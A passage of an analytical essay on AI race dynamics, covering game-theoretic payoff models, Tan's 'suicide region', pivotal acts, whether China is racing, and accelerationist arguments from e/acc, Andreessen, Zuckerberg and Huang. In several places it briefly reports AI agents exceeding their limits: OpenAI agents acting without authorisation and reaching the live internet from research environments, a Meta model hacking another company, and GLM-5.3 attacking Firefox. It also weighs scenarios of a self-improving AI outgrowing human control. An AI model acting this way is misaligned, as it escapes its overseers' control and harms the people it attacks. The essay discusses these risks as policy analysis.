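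The case for several AI powers doesn't refute the claim that they would *probably* lead to catastrophe. A balance of power and peaceful bargaining work best with a few powers, gradual progress and reliable inspections, and nobody can count on any of these. The dangers of a single AI power are a reason to prefer several, but they don't make several less likely to fight.

The choice also depends on how long the world has to stay safe. Suppose a single AI power has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, all of it at the start, while several powers together have a 1 per cent chance each year. Having several is then safer for about 50 years and more dangerous after that, unless the yearly risk falls. If the risk from a single power is 90 per cent, as in the thought experiment where only a tenth of AGIs are friendly, having several is safer for almost 230 years. So someone who expects rivalry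 to end in catastrophe eventually could still prefer several AI powers at first, to gain time for a better arrangement.

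## Racing to dominance for fear of a multipolar world

Someone who expects rivalry between AI powers to end in catastrophe might try to ensure that there is only one AI power. If they want that power to be their own country, it has to build AGI first. Fear of a multipolar world can therefore be a reason to build AGI faster, even for people who think building it is dangerous.

### Two fears behind the same race

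Some people who want their own side to win fear a multipolar world itself, because they expect AI powers of similar strength to attack each other sooner or later. Others fear a particular rival's victory, usually China's, and could live with a balance of power if they had to. From an American point of view, the two fears in their pure forms lead to different rankings:

| | Fear of a multipolar world | Fear of China's victory |
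|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | Only the United States has superintelligence | Only the United States has superintelligence |
| Second best | Only China has it | Both have it |
| Worst | Both have it | Only China has it |
| What to do if the United States can't win outright | Let China win | Keep up with China |

Fear of a multipolar world and fear of China are both reasons to race while the United States can still win. Once it can't, someone who thinks parity is the worst outcome should prefer even a Chinese monopoly, while someone who fears only China should prefer parity. A superintelligence in British hands would also worry someone who fears a multipolar world, but almost no one who fears only China.

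In the United States, the public case for racing rests mostly on fear of China. For example, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote an essay from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls Chinese dominance the "single greatest risk of AI".

### Aschenbrenner's argument and American policy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. Since China could still get it first, he thinks the survival of the free world is at stake.

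He also argues that racing could make AI safer. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". The United States could give up part of its lead to work on alignment during an intelligence explosion, then use its strength to negotiate international safety rules.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind the case for racing:

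1. It is possible to build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while its competitors don't will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some other actor is racing to AGI or is likely to.

American policy has moved towards this view. In 2024, an American commission's top recommendation to Congress was a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes President Trump saying that America started the AI race and is going to win it. In September 2026 he said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

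Companies use the argument too. OpenAI has opposed some rules on copyrighted material, saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals.

The US government hasn't always acted as if it were determined to win outright. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It has since been tightening chip controls again, but a country that believed its survival depended on winning would hardly have let its rival buy those chips.

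### When racing is the better choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a table of payoffs to show why racing can look unavoidable. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

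The risk of catastrophe can change the game. As an illustration, suppose that a catastrophe gives each side a payoff of −10. It happens with probability *r* if one side races, with probability *q* if both do, and never if both hold back. The average payoffs are then:

- 4(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 4 − 14*r* for a side that races alone
- −10*r* for a side that holds back while the other races
- 2(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 2 − 12*q* for each side if both race

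Holding back together is still worth 3 to each. The result depends on both probabilities:

| Risk if one races (*r*) | Risk if both race (*q*) | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both racing | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 3.3 | −0.5 | 1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | 1.2 | −2 | −0.4 | Stag hunt |
| 5% | 30% | 3.3 | −0.5 | −1.6 | Chicken |
| 10% | 30% | 2.6 | −1 | −1.6 | Holding back is always better |

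When both risks are 5 per cent, the danger is too small to change the original advice. When both are 20 per cent, neither side wants to start a race, but each would join one the other had started. In this stag hunt, a side does best to hold back if it thinks its rival is less than about 53 per cent likely to race. So distrust can lead both sides to race even when both would prefer to hold back.

In the game of chicken, each side would like to race alone but does better to hold back if it is sure the other will race. In the last case, the danger is large enough that a side should hold back whatever its rival does.

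If catastrophe is equally likely whether one side races or both do, the danger gives a side no reason to hold back once its rival is racing. Holding back would give up the chance of winning without making a catastrophe less likely. Even if the risk were 99 per cent in both cases, racing would be worth −9.88 and holding back −9.9. Restraint against a racing rival is justified only if joining the race adds enough danger. If the risk with one racer is 5 per cent, the risk with two has to be above about 21 per cent for holding back to be the better choice.

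People can agree that an AI race is very dangerous and still disagree about whether to join it. If competition makes developers cut safety, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a second racer adds to the danger. But a government that considers itself more careful than its rival may believe its entry makes the world safer.

### The suicide region

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, examines the case in which holding back doesn't reduce the danger. He uses the term "suicide region" for the same trap that the Lowy Institute essay describes. In his model, two rivals are deciding whether to deploy AGI, and five numbers matter:

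- *V*, the value of an AGI that works as intended
- *I*, the cost of deploying it
- *π*, the probability that it is aligned and causes no catastrophe
- *S*, the share of its value that goes to the side that comes second
- *D*, the cost of a catastrophe to each side

The leader, who deploys first, can expect

(1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

and the follower can expect

*SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a side compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

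*V* > *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*)

however terrible the catastrophe would be. But the leader can expect to gain anything from deploying only if

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*)

In the suicide region, which lies between these two thresholds, each side rushes to deploy AGI although it expects a loss from doing so. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) shows that the region exists whenever *D* is larger than *IS*/((1 − 2*S*)(1 − *π*)). If the winner takes everything, *S* is 0, and any risk of catastrophe is enough to create the region.

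Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned and the winner takes everything. The thresholds are then:

| Cost of catastrophe to each side | *V* above which leading beats following | *V* above which the leader expects a gain | *V* above which the two sides together gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

A worse catastrophe widens the suicide region but doesn't delay deployment. If *V* is 30 and each side loses 100 in a catastrophe, the leader expects to lose 6 and the follower 20, so both hurry to be the leader.

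However, both sides would get a payoff of 0 if neither deployed AGI, and a side that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Much as in the stag hunt, the suicide region is therefore a trap only for sides that expect their rivals to deploy. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will accelerate by default. He contrasts this with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states can still choose whether to start racing. In that model, restraint by both sides can be stable if the risk from misaligned AGI outweighs the advantage of being first.

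The catastrophe term also cancels only if AGI is equally safe whoever deploys it. If a rival could raise its chance of success from 80 to 95 per cent when nobody was chasing it, the loss from following would be 5 in the example, while the loss from leading would still be 6.

A side that believes it is safer than its rival has an extra reason to race, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe, *D*, multiplied by the difference between the two sides' chances of success. Suppose a company gives itself a 90 per cent chance and its rival 80 per cent, and *D* is 100. The premium is then 10, which offsets the company's whole expected loss from deploying, so it would deploy even an AGI of almost no economic value to keep its rival from going first. The people most afraid of a catastrophe then race the hardest. Tan sees this reasoning in statements by the heads of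 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Rivals can each sincerely believe that they are the safest, though at most one of them is right.

### Making it less attractive to deploy first

In one of Tan's two proposals for closing the suicide region, a regulator would require whoever deploys AGI to put up a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would pay, so this cost wouldn't cancel out. If a catastrophe costs each side 100, as in the earlier example, a deposit of 100 raises the racing threshold to 37.5, which closes the region. A deposit of 200 raises it to 62.5, where the two sides together break even. Tan admits that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still delay deployment.

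The rivals could also agree in advance to share the gains from AGI. In the same example, giving the follower 40 per cent raises the racing threshold to 62.5. If the follower gets half, nobody gains by going first.

Both proposals are very hard to enforce. A deposit requires an authority that both Washington and Beijing obey. Sharing requires the winner to keep its promise when it may be strong enough to ignore everyone else. The same commitment problem can prevent a peaceful bargain over superintelligence. The proposals are easier to apply to companies under one government.

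To avoid the need for a world authority, Kapelko proposes a voluntary matchmaker that would help AI laboratories share computing power, data and research, charge them a fee for each deal, and spend the money on alignment research. Laboratories would join because finding partners and negotiating terms on their own costs more than the fee. But the deals would also speed up AI development, and Kapelko recognises that the scheme would backfire if too much of the research it paid for made AI more capable. The scheme also seems much better suited to companies than to secret government projects.

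Tan doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, because learning that a catastrophe would be worse than expected doesn't change the racing threshold. A company that considers itself safer than its rivals might even speed up. But a higher estimate of *D* widens the range of cases in which both sides would prefer that nobody deploy AGI. A disaster could therefore make governments more willing to sign an agreement, even if it gave no government a reason to stop on its own.

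### The case against racing

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also imply that racing is dangerous. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally. If so, a state that sees its rival about to win has a strong reason to attack it. The paper adds that racing would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI, and that even a victory could undermine liberal democracy in the winning country by putting so much power in so few hands.

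*The Manhattan Trap* concludes that rivals face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, and could avoid a race if they could verify each other's restraint. It argues that verification is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. That would be true of a separate government programme, but it is much less clear in today's race, in which companies develop their most advanced models partly to sell them to the public. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

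Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising their table of payoffs in three steps:

| | Both hold back | Racing alone | Holding back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

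They emphasise that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma after they count the dangers. Doubt that the winner would dominate removes the extra reward for racing alone, but racing still never does worse than holding back. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they add the benefits of cooperation, so their argument depends heavily on those benefits.

They may also understate their own case. If the winner of a race gains less power than racers expect, the loser should also suffer less. If the payoff for holding back while a rival races rose from 0 to above 1, holding back would be the better choice even then.

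Racers can reply that slowing down wouldn't help much with safety. Alignment researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, and future models may do much of the research themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be partly true, but they give several reasons why a race would still make AI more dangerous:

- If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it.
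- Tests that reveal a dangerous model are useful only if the developer is willing to stop.
- Even aligned AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse, preventive war or a gradual loss of human control. Preventing these takes laws and treaties, which are slow to write.
- Rivals keep their research secret, so the public can't properly debate or oversee it.

The best reply from those who favor racing is that these dangers will exist anyway if China is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They deny that any country is in that position, because a rival's decision depends partly on the country's own. Announcing a race can persuade the rival that it has no choice but to join.

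This is a good answer as long as the rival hasn't decided whether to race. It becomes weaker if the rival starts a large secret project, because a country that waits for proof may wait too long. But racing early to be safe may start a race that nobody else wanted.

### Whether the winner could use its lead for safety

Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in Aschenbrenner's plan to use an American lead for safety. The United States would have to get superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack. It would then have to intimidate China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without causing unacceptable harm. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States, and the United States might not win the race.

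Supporters of racing can answer that tyranny is more likely under a Chinese monopoly than under an American one. If they are right, that is a reason to prefer an American victory, but it doesn't show that racing is worth the danger. Someone who thinks racing raises the chance of human extinction by 10 percentage points, for example, would have to weigh that against how much racing lowers the chance of Chinese domination.

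Racing may also fail to produce a longer lead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and could gain three more months by speeding up. If China doesn't speed up, the United States has ten months to spend on safety. If China speeds up equally, the lead is still seven months, but both countries reach AGI sooner and with less safety research done.

The plan also requires a government that wants to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence is aligned. A leader who believes that every month matters may find it hard to give up several just before victory. Still, Aschenbrenner's argument has some merit if a rival will race regardless, because a side that is months ahead has time for precautions it would otherwise have to skip.

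### Whether a lead would bring dominance

Most of the case for racing depends on the winner gaining dominance. A country whose AGI is slightly better than its rival's may have an advantage in many fields without being able to defeat that rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with hypothetical capability levels. An AI at level 30 might overpower a country whose AI is at level 15, but not one whose AI is at level 29.

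They give several reasons to doubt that anyone could get so far ahead:

- Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, because followers can train their models on the outputs of better ones.
- States can steal models. On a five-level scale of security, where level 5 means withstanding the most capable states' top-priority attacks, experts generally put AI companies at 2 or 3 in 2025.
- A rival that expects to lose may sabotage the leader or bomb its data centres.
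- Military power may depend mainly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to build however clever the AI is.

Theft alone could keep the race close. Suppose two rivals start even, but the leader advances two levels a month and the other advances one. Without theft, the gap would reach 15 levels after 15 months. But if the slower rival steals the leader's latest model every six months, and can run and improve it, the gap never grows beyond six levels.

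Racers reply that an intelligence explosion could widen the gap before a rival had time to catch up, and that AI could help companies protect their models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that both are possible, but argue that an intelligence explosion would also make the AI harder to control, and a government can't dominate the world with an AI it doesn't control. Racers who rely on an intelligence explosion therefore need to explain how the winner would keep control of its AI.

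If James Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive AGI, even a very large lead wouldn't let the United States conquer China.

### Pivotal acts

Getting AGI first doesn't make the world unipolar for long if others can build it a few months later. So someone who fears a multipolar world also needs the winner to stop everyone else from building it. One proposal is for the winner to do this through a pivotal act. Eliezer Yudkowsky's best-known example is an AI that destroys the world's advanced computer chips. He uses this example mainly to show how powerful the AI would have to be.

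The case for such an act is strongest if any later AGI could cause a catastrophe, because a careful developer who built a safe AGI and left everyone else alone would then make little difference. The same reasoning applies to obedient AGI if it would keep spreading until it reached someone willing to use it for mass murder.

In 2022 Andrew Critch, who wrote the production-web stories, objected to laboratories planning "pivotal acts", such as shutting down their rivals by force. He argued that such a plan gives rivals good reason to fear the laboratory, which makes them less willing to cooperate and more likely to race. It also damages trust inside the laboratory, because staff have to accept that a few colleagues may seize enormous power. Critch also disputed that a single organisation has to stop dangerous AI on its own. A laboratory could show the world how dangerous its AI is and leave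 governments and other institutions to regulate it. He preferred this shared "pivotal process" to a unilateral act.

Supporters can reply that governments may be too slow if AGI is about to spread within months. That worry is serious, but it doesn't make the act safer. If the United States used AI to disable every Chinese data centre, it would be attacking a nuclear power. Success would also leave one group with more power than anyone has ever had, and the rest of the world would have to hope that the group used it well.

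People who fear only China's victory don't need to take such an extreme step. They can settle for staying ahead, or for preventing China from getting far ahead, which is much easier.

### Whether China is racing

The case for racing depends heavily on what China is doing. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues concluded that China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also didn't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly observed in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and that many advanced models were open-weight.

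Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from lighter regulation if politicians believe in the race. That interest is a reason to ask for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the claim false.

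Chinese companies' release of open-weight models is some of the best evidence that China isn't seeking sole control of AI, because a government that wanted a monopoly would be unlikely to let its companies give their best models away. It is weaker evidence that China doesn't want to catch up, since a country that is behind can give models away to gain users and influence, then stop once it is ahead.

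Chinese companies compete hard with American ones for customers, but that doesn't mean their government is trying to dominate the world. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, so its leaders' views may be changing.

A secret programme could exist without leaving public evidence, and the United States hid much of its work on the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The data centres for a superintelligence project would be hard to hide, but it might not be hard to hide what they were for. The lack of visible racing is therefore evidence against a Chinese race, but it doesn't rule one out.

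On this evidence, the United States has reason to watch China closely and to protect American models from theft. It can do both without cutting safety work or announcing that it aims to dominate. Such announcements could make a race more likely, because Chinese leaders who believe that whoever wins AI wins everything have the same reason to race as American leaders do. Signs that Chinese leaders had decided to race could include a large state programme to build AGI, limits on where AI researchers may work, and a sudden end to the release of China's best models.

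## Accelerating in the belief that a multipolar world is safe enough

Many accelerationists want AI to advance quickly because they think a world where many people have powerful AI would be safe enough. They worry more about delay, or about a few people keeping the technology to themselves. They reject different steps in the argument for catastrophe, so an objection to one accelerationist's view may not apply to another's.

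### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, grew out of conversations among pseudonymous Twitter users in 2022. Its best-known founders call themselves Beff Jezos (the physicist Guillaume Verdon) and Bayeslord. In a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the group bonded over mocking AI safety advocates and others who, in his view, want to control everyone's lives.

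The movement's principles, which Jezos wrote up as beff, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from physics:

1. The universe favours arrangements of matter that capture energy and use it up. Living things do this, and they do more of it by reproducing.
2. Intelligence helps living things find resources. Markets do the same for a civilisation, by moving resources to the firms that make good use of them.
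3. Markets adapt faster when firms try many different things. Central planners see too little of a complex economy to steer it, and the whole system suffers if the people at the top are corrupt.
4. Governments should therefore let competition decide how people use AI.

For the third step, the notes rely on Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, selection raises the average number of copies that individuals leave by

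Var(*w*) / *w̄*

in each generation, where *w* is how many copies an individual leaves, *w̄* is the average, and Var, the variance, measures how much individuals differ. If half of all firms leave 1.2 copies and half leave 1, the average rises from 1.1 to about 1.109. If every firm leaves 1.1, it stays where it is.

This is the Price equation that Dan Hendrycks's argument rests on, with success at spreading as the trait. Hendrycks and Jezos agree about the mathematics but draw opposite conclusions. They can do so because the theorem concerns only what spreads, which could be a firm that sells a good medicine or an AI that is hard to switch off.

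Jezos's better argument is that if one authority controls AI and makes a mistake, everyone suffers at once, whereas competing firms can learn from one another's failures. But firms can learn from a failure only if they survive it. Suppose 100 firms each run an independent experiment with a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong. If a failure ruins only the firm responsible, the economy loses about one firm and the other 99 learn something. If a single failure would kill everyone, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent.

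An e/acc supporter can answer that a world authority could make the fatal mistake too, with nobody left to correct it. That is a good reason to oppose a global monopoly on AI, but a weaker one to oppose all limits, because governments can forbid a few experiments and leave the rest to the market. For example, thousands of companies and universities work on viruses, but only two laboratories worldwide have permission to keep live smallpox virus.

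Jezos also disagrees about what would count as a catastrophe. The notes express "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and he calls himself a post-humanist who expects intelligence to spread to the stars in non-biological form. He isn't worried that unconscious machines will replace conscious beings, because he thinks evolution favours consciousness. The notes offer no evidence for this, and it is hard to see why a factory would run better if its AI were conscious.

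If machines did replace people, Jezos might call it progress, but his argument gives people no reason to expect to survive. One reader of the notes compares him to a doctor who could treat a patient's cancer but declines because he believes the universe wills her body to feed younger life. Even if physics favours an outcome, it doesn't follow that people should want it. Many people who use the e/acc label don't share Jezos's cosmic views. They like new technology, expect it to make lives longer and better, and think rogue AI is extremely unlikely.

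### Andreessen and the fear of China

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, published the essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. As Shin (2023) summarises it, AI could bring a utopia of shared wealth and extraordinary productivity. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, a conversation about the essay, Andreessen and Casado (2023) discuss why the free market should decide AI's future.

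Andreessen denies that AI will turn on people. He regards it as a machine without wants, no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also asks what evidence could prove the pessimists wrong. He points out that most of what criminals and terrorists might do with AI is already illegal, and that the authorities can use AI to stop them.

The toaster argument does not address the danger from rivalry, because an AI without wants will still plan an attack if its owner asks for one. Later events have also weakened the argument. In 2026 OpenAI had to warn more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which did things nobody had asked for, whether or not they wanted anything. His demand for testable claims is fairer. Nobody can test "AI will kill us all" in advance, but researchers can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen or tries to escape its controls.

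Andreessen's most persuasive argument is about who benefits from regulation. During Prohibition in the United States, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from the ban. He thinks large AI companies are in the bootleggers' position, since expensive safety rules would protect them from start-ups. Rules can have this effect, which is a reason to apply them only to the largest projects. But investors in AI start-ups also profit if governments decide against regulation, so the motives on either side don't show whether regulation is needed.

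His view of China fits badly with the rest of the essay. He describes Chinese dominance as the greatest risk of AI and wants American and Western AI to dominate the world, eventually even inside China. He also wants open-source AI to spread freely, although anyone in Beijing can download an open American model. If wide access prevents any country from dominating, Chinese dominance is a small risk. If it doesn't, spreading AI doesn't protect anyone from a monopoly.

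Andreessen could reply that by dominance he means supplying most of the world's AI, as American companies supply most of its operating systems, which would be compatible with wide access. But a large market share is worth fearing only if it gives the supplier power over its customers, and then the rest of the world should fear American dominance too.

### Zuckerberg's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, gives the most detailed accelerationist account of safety. He argues that the danger comes from unequal access to superintelligence, not from its spread, and that the remedy is to give it to everyone.

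He asks readers to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would win in court even when they were wrong. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when some people can afford much better lawyers than others. In the same way, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

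The courtroom example depends not only on equal lawyers but also on a judge who applies the same law to both sides and police who enforce the verdict. Two governments with superintelligent armies have no judge above them. Access might not be equal either, because Zuckerberg plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power, so the richer side in a lawsuit could still buy the better lawyer.

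Zuckerberg's argument about cybersecurity is stronger. He argues that attackers and defenders will often use the same models, but that the police, armed forces and large companies can run them on far more computers. He adds that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used widely available open models to repair its systems after a security incident. The main difficulty is the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere. GLM-5.3 exploited this delay when it attacked Firefox. Zuckerberg proposes that AI companies give the government unfinished versions of their models, along with engineers, so that it can protect critical systems before the models are released. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on giving defenders the technology before everyone else.

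Biological weapons are a harder case for his view. He observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so on a large scale, perhaps because there is little money in it. He would control the physical materials, approve new treatments faster, and change course if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for examples is reasonable if the first ones are small, but the correction comes too late if the first is an engineered virus that kills 100 million people. The rarity of large-scale harm so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because the few people who wanted to cause mass death usually lacked the skill, which AI could supply.

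Zuckerberg warns that restricting what individuals can do with AI leads towards centralisation. But some restrictions, such as legal liability and independent audits, could make AI safer without giving control of it to a few people or companies. Zuckerberg might answer that whoever runs the audits decides who gets the technology. He accepts some oversight, and says Meta's independent directors will have to approve its safety criteria and check each release against them. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, is unconvinced and calls Zuckerberg's essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". Meta stands to gain if billions of people use its AI, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

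The technology newsletter Platformer objects that Zuckerberg has redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, when the pressing question is whether anyone can control the systems at all. The timing didn't help his case, since the essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

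Zuckerberg does discuss control, but part of his answer is nearly circular. He reasons that billions of people will adopt personal agents only if they trust them, so mass adoption would mean that the problem of aligning agents with their users had been solved. Mass adoption would be evidence that the agents handle ordinary tasks well, but little evidence of how they behave in rare situations where an error could be catastrophic, because most users never encounter such situations.

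He also concedes that a balance of power could fail. An AI that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each unit of electricity. With only 1 per cent of the world's computing power, it would then outweigh the rest of the world combined, since 1 × 100 is more than 99. He hopes several laboratories will reach this stage at about the same time, and wants them to reserve a large majority of their computing power for people's own goals.

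A majority of the computing power may not be nearly enough. If people's agents have 80 per cent of it, a self-improving AI with the other 20 per cent comes out ahead once it is more than four times as efficient. Zuckerberg's remedy therefore works only if improvements reach everyone else's agents quickly. He says elsewhere in the essay that competitors copy innovations within months, which is fast enough if self-improvement takes years but far too slow if it takes weeks.

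He also shares Andreessen's difficulty with China. He wants everyone to have superintelligence, yet supports American export controls on chips and wants to slow geopolitical rivals. He thinks the United States could lose its lead if its models were delayed by even a month, although he accepts that taking longer may be safer when the lead is more than a few months.

### Huang's race without a finishing line

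Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, denies that anyone will win the AI race outright. In April 2025 he called it "a long-term, infinite race", according to Cove's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China is ‘right behind’ in AI*. Gulf News' *US-China rivalry turns AI governance into the new battleground for global power* quotes the phrase as "infinite game". That term comes from the philosopher James Carse, who contrasted finite games, which people play to win, with infinite games, which they play to keep playing.

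Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang believes no single moment will decide the AI contest (Dixit, 2025, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AI progress will come in waves*). He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI moves "a click ahead, not a galaxy ahead" (eWeek, *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*). He expects the leading developers to stay close together and their AIs to check one another, much as security companies share fixes before an attack can spread.

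If Huang is right, nobody gets the large, sudden lead that would make a first strike tempting, and defenders have time to respond to each advance. The record so far supports him, with leads of weeks between models and months between countries, according to Epoch AI's figures. The same belief could also make the race safer, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states take more precautions when a small lead doesn't decide who wins.

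An endless game also gives rivals a reason to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma from the case for racing, each side gets 3 per round if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. Suppose there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, and that once one side races, its rival races in every later round. The game lasts 10 rounds on average, so a side expects 3 × 10 = 30 if both keep holding back, but only 4 + 2 × 9 = 22 if it races from the start. Holding back earns more whenever the chance of another round is above 50 per cent, provided each side can see what the other is doing.

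Huang instead said in September 2026 that the industry should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else", though he added that companies should never ship unsafe products, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says there’s ‘0% chance’ that world will end* (2026). In CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), he argues that whoever applies a technology "first and most" wins the industrial revolution it brings. His example is electricity, which he says Britain invented and the United States used faster and more widely. A country that loses this kind of race ends up somewhat poorer than the winner, which is far milder than being conquered.

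But a race without a finishing line can still have accidents, and each extra year adds to the risk unless the yearly risk falls. One competitor can also eliminate the others. Huang responds to fears of an intelligence explosion by calling AI self-improvement ordinary engineering. According to *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠”* (龙, 2026), he said a company can use such methods internally as long as it evaluates and tests the result before releasing it. This overlooks what can happen before release. OpenAI's agents reached the live internet from inside its research environments, so a test at release would have come too late.

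Huang lists predictions about AI that he says have failed, including one that it would replace radiologists within five years. He also mentions that people once thought GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was too dangerous to release. Zuckerberg similarly argues that people have feared each great technological advance, and that each time humanity has ended up richer and freer.

This history is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom, but it can't rule out a moderate risk. If each of 20 major technologies had carried a 5 per cent chance of global catastrophe, humanity would still have had a 36 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Few past technologies could have killed everyone. Nuclear weapons came closest, and they didn't spread freely because governments controlled them and the materials were scarce.

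Huang told CBS News there was a "0 per cent chance" that the world would end in 2030. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) reports that only weeks earlier he had said laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control. The two statements can be consistent if he trusts laboratories to slow down when they need to. He also sells chips to most of the companies he is advising to hurry, which is a reason to trust his certainty somewhat less.

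### What delay costs

Accelerationists point out that delaying AI can also harm people. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Andreessen published in October 2023, describes deaths as "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people stopped that AI from existing. Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and he now thinks AI could bring that about much sooner.

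About 60 million people die each year. Suppose AGI would prevent a third of those deaths. A one-year delay would then cost 20 million lives, and to save more people than that, it has to reduce the risk of a catastrophe by at least the following amount:

| Catastrophe | Deaths | Reduction in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 8.2 billion | 0.24 percentage points |
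| A nuclear war | 1 billion | 2 percentage points |
| An engineered pandemic | 100 million | 20 percentage points |

So the argument from lost lives is powerful against someone who fears a limited disaster but much weaker against someone who fears extinction, especially if future generations count. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, on a utilitarian view, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The table leaves out permanent tyranny and loss of control because they might kill nobody.

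The figure of 20 million is probably too high, because a year's delay in AGI wouldn't delay every cure by a year. New drugs also need trials, approval and factories. Zuckerberg himself wants the American drug regulator to change its procedures to keep up with AI. Researchers could also keep using specialised medical AI while companies held back their most powerful general systems.

The best accelerationist answer is that delay doesn't reduce risk by itself. If nobody improves safety during a year's delay, people die whom earlier AI would have saved, and the risk is no lower. If only careful companies stop, the delay may even make things worse by letting careless ones catch up. Anyone who proposes a delay therefore has to explain what people would do with the time and who would have to stop.

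### Kreps on getting through the dangerous period faster

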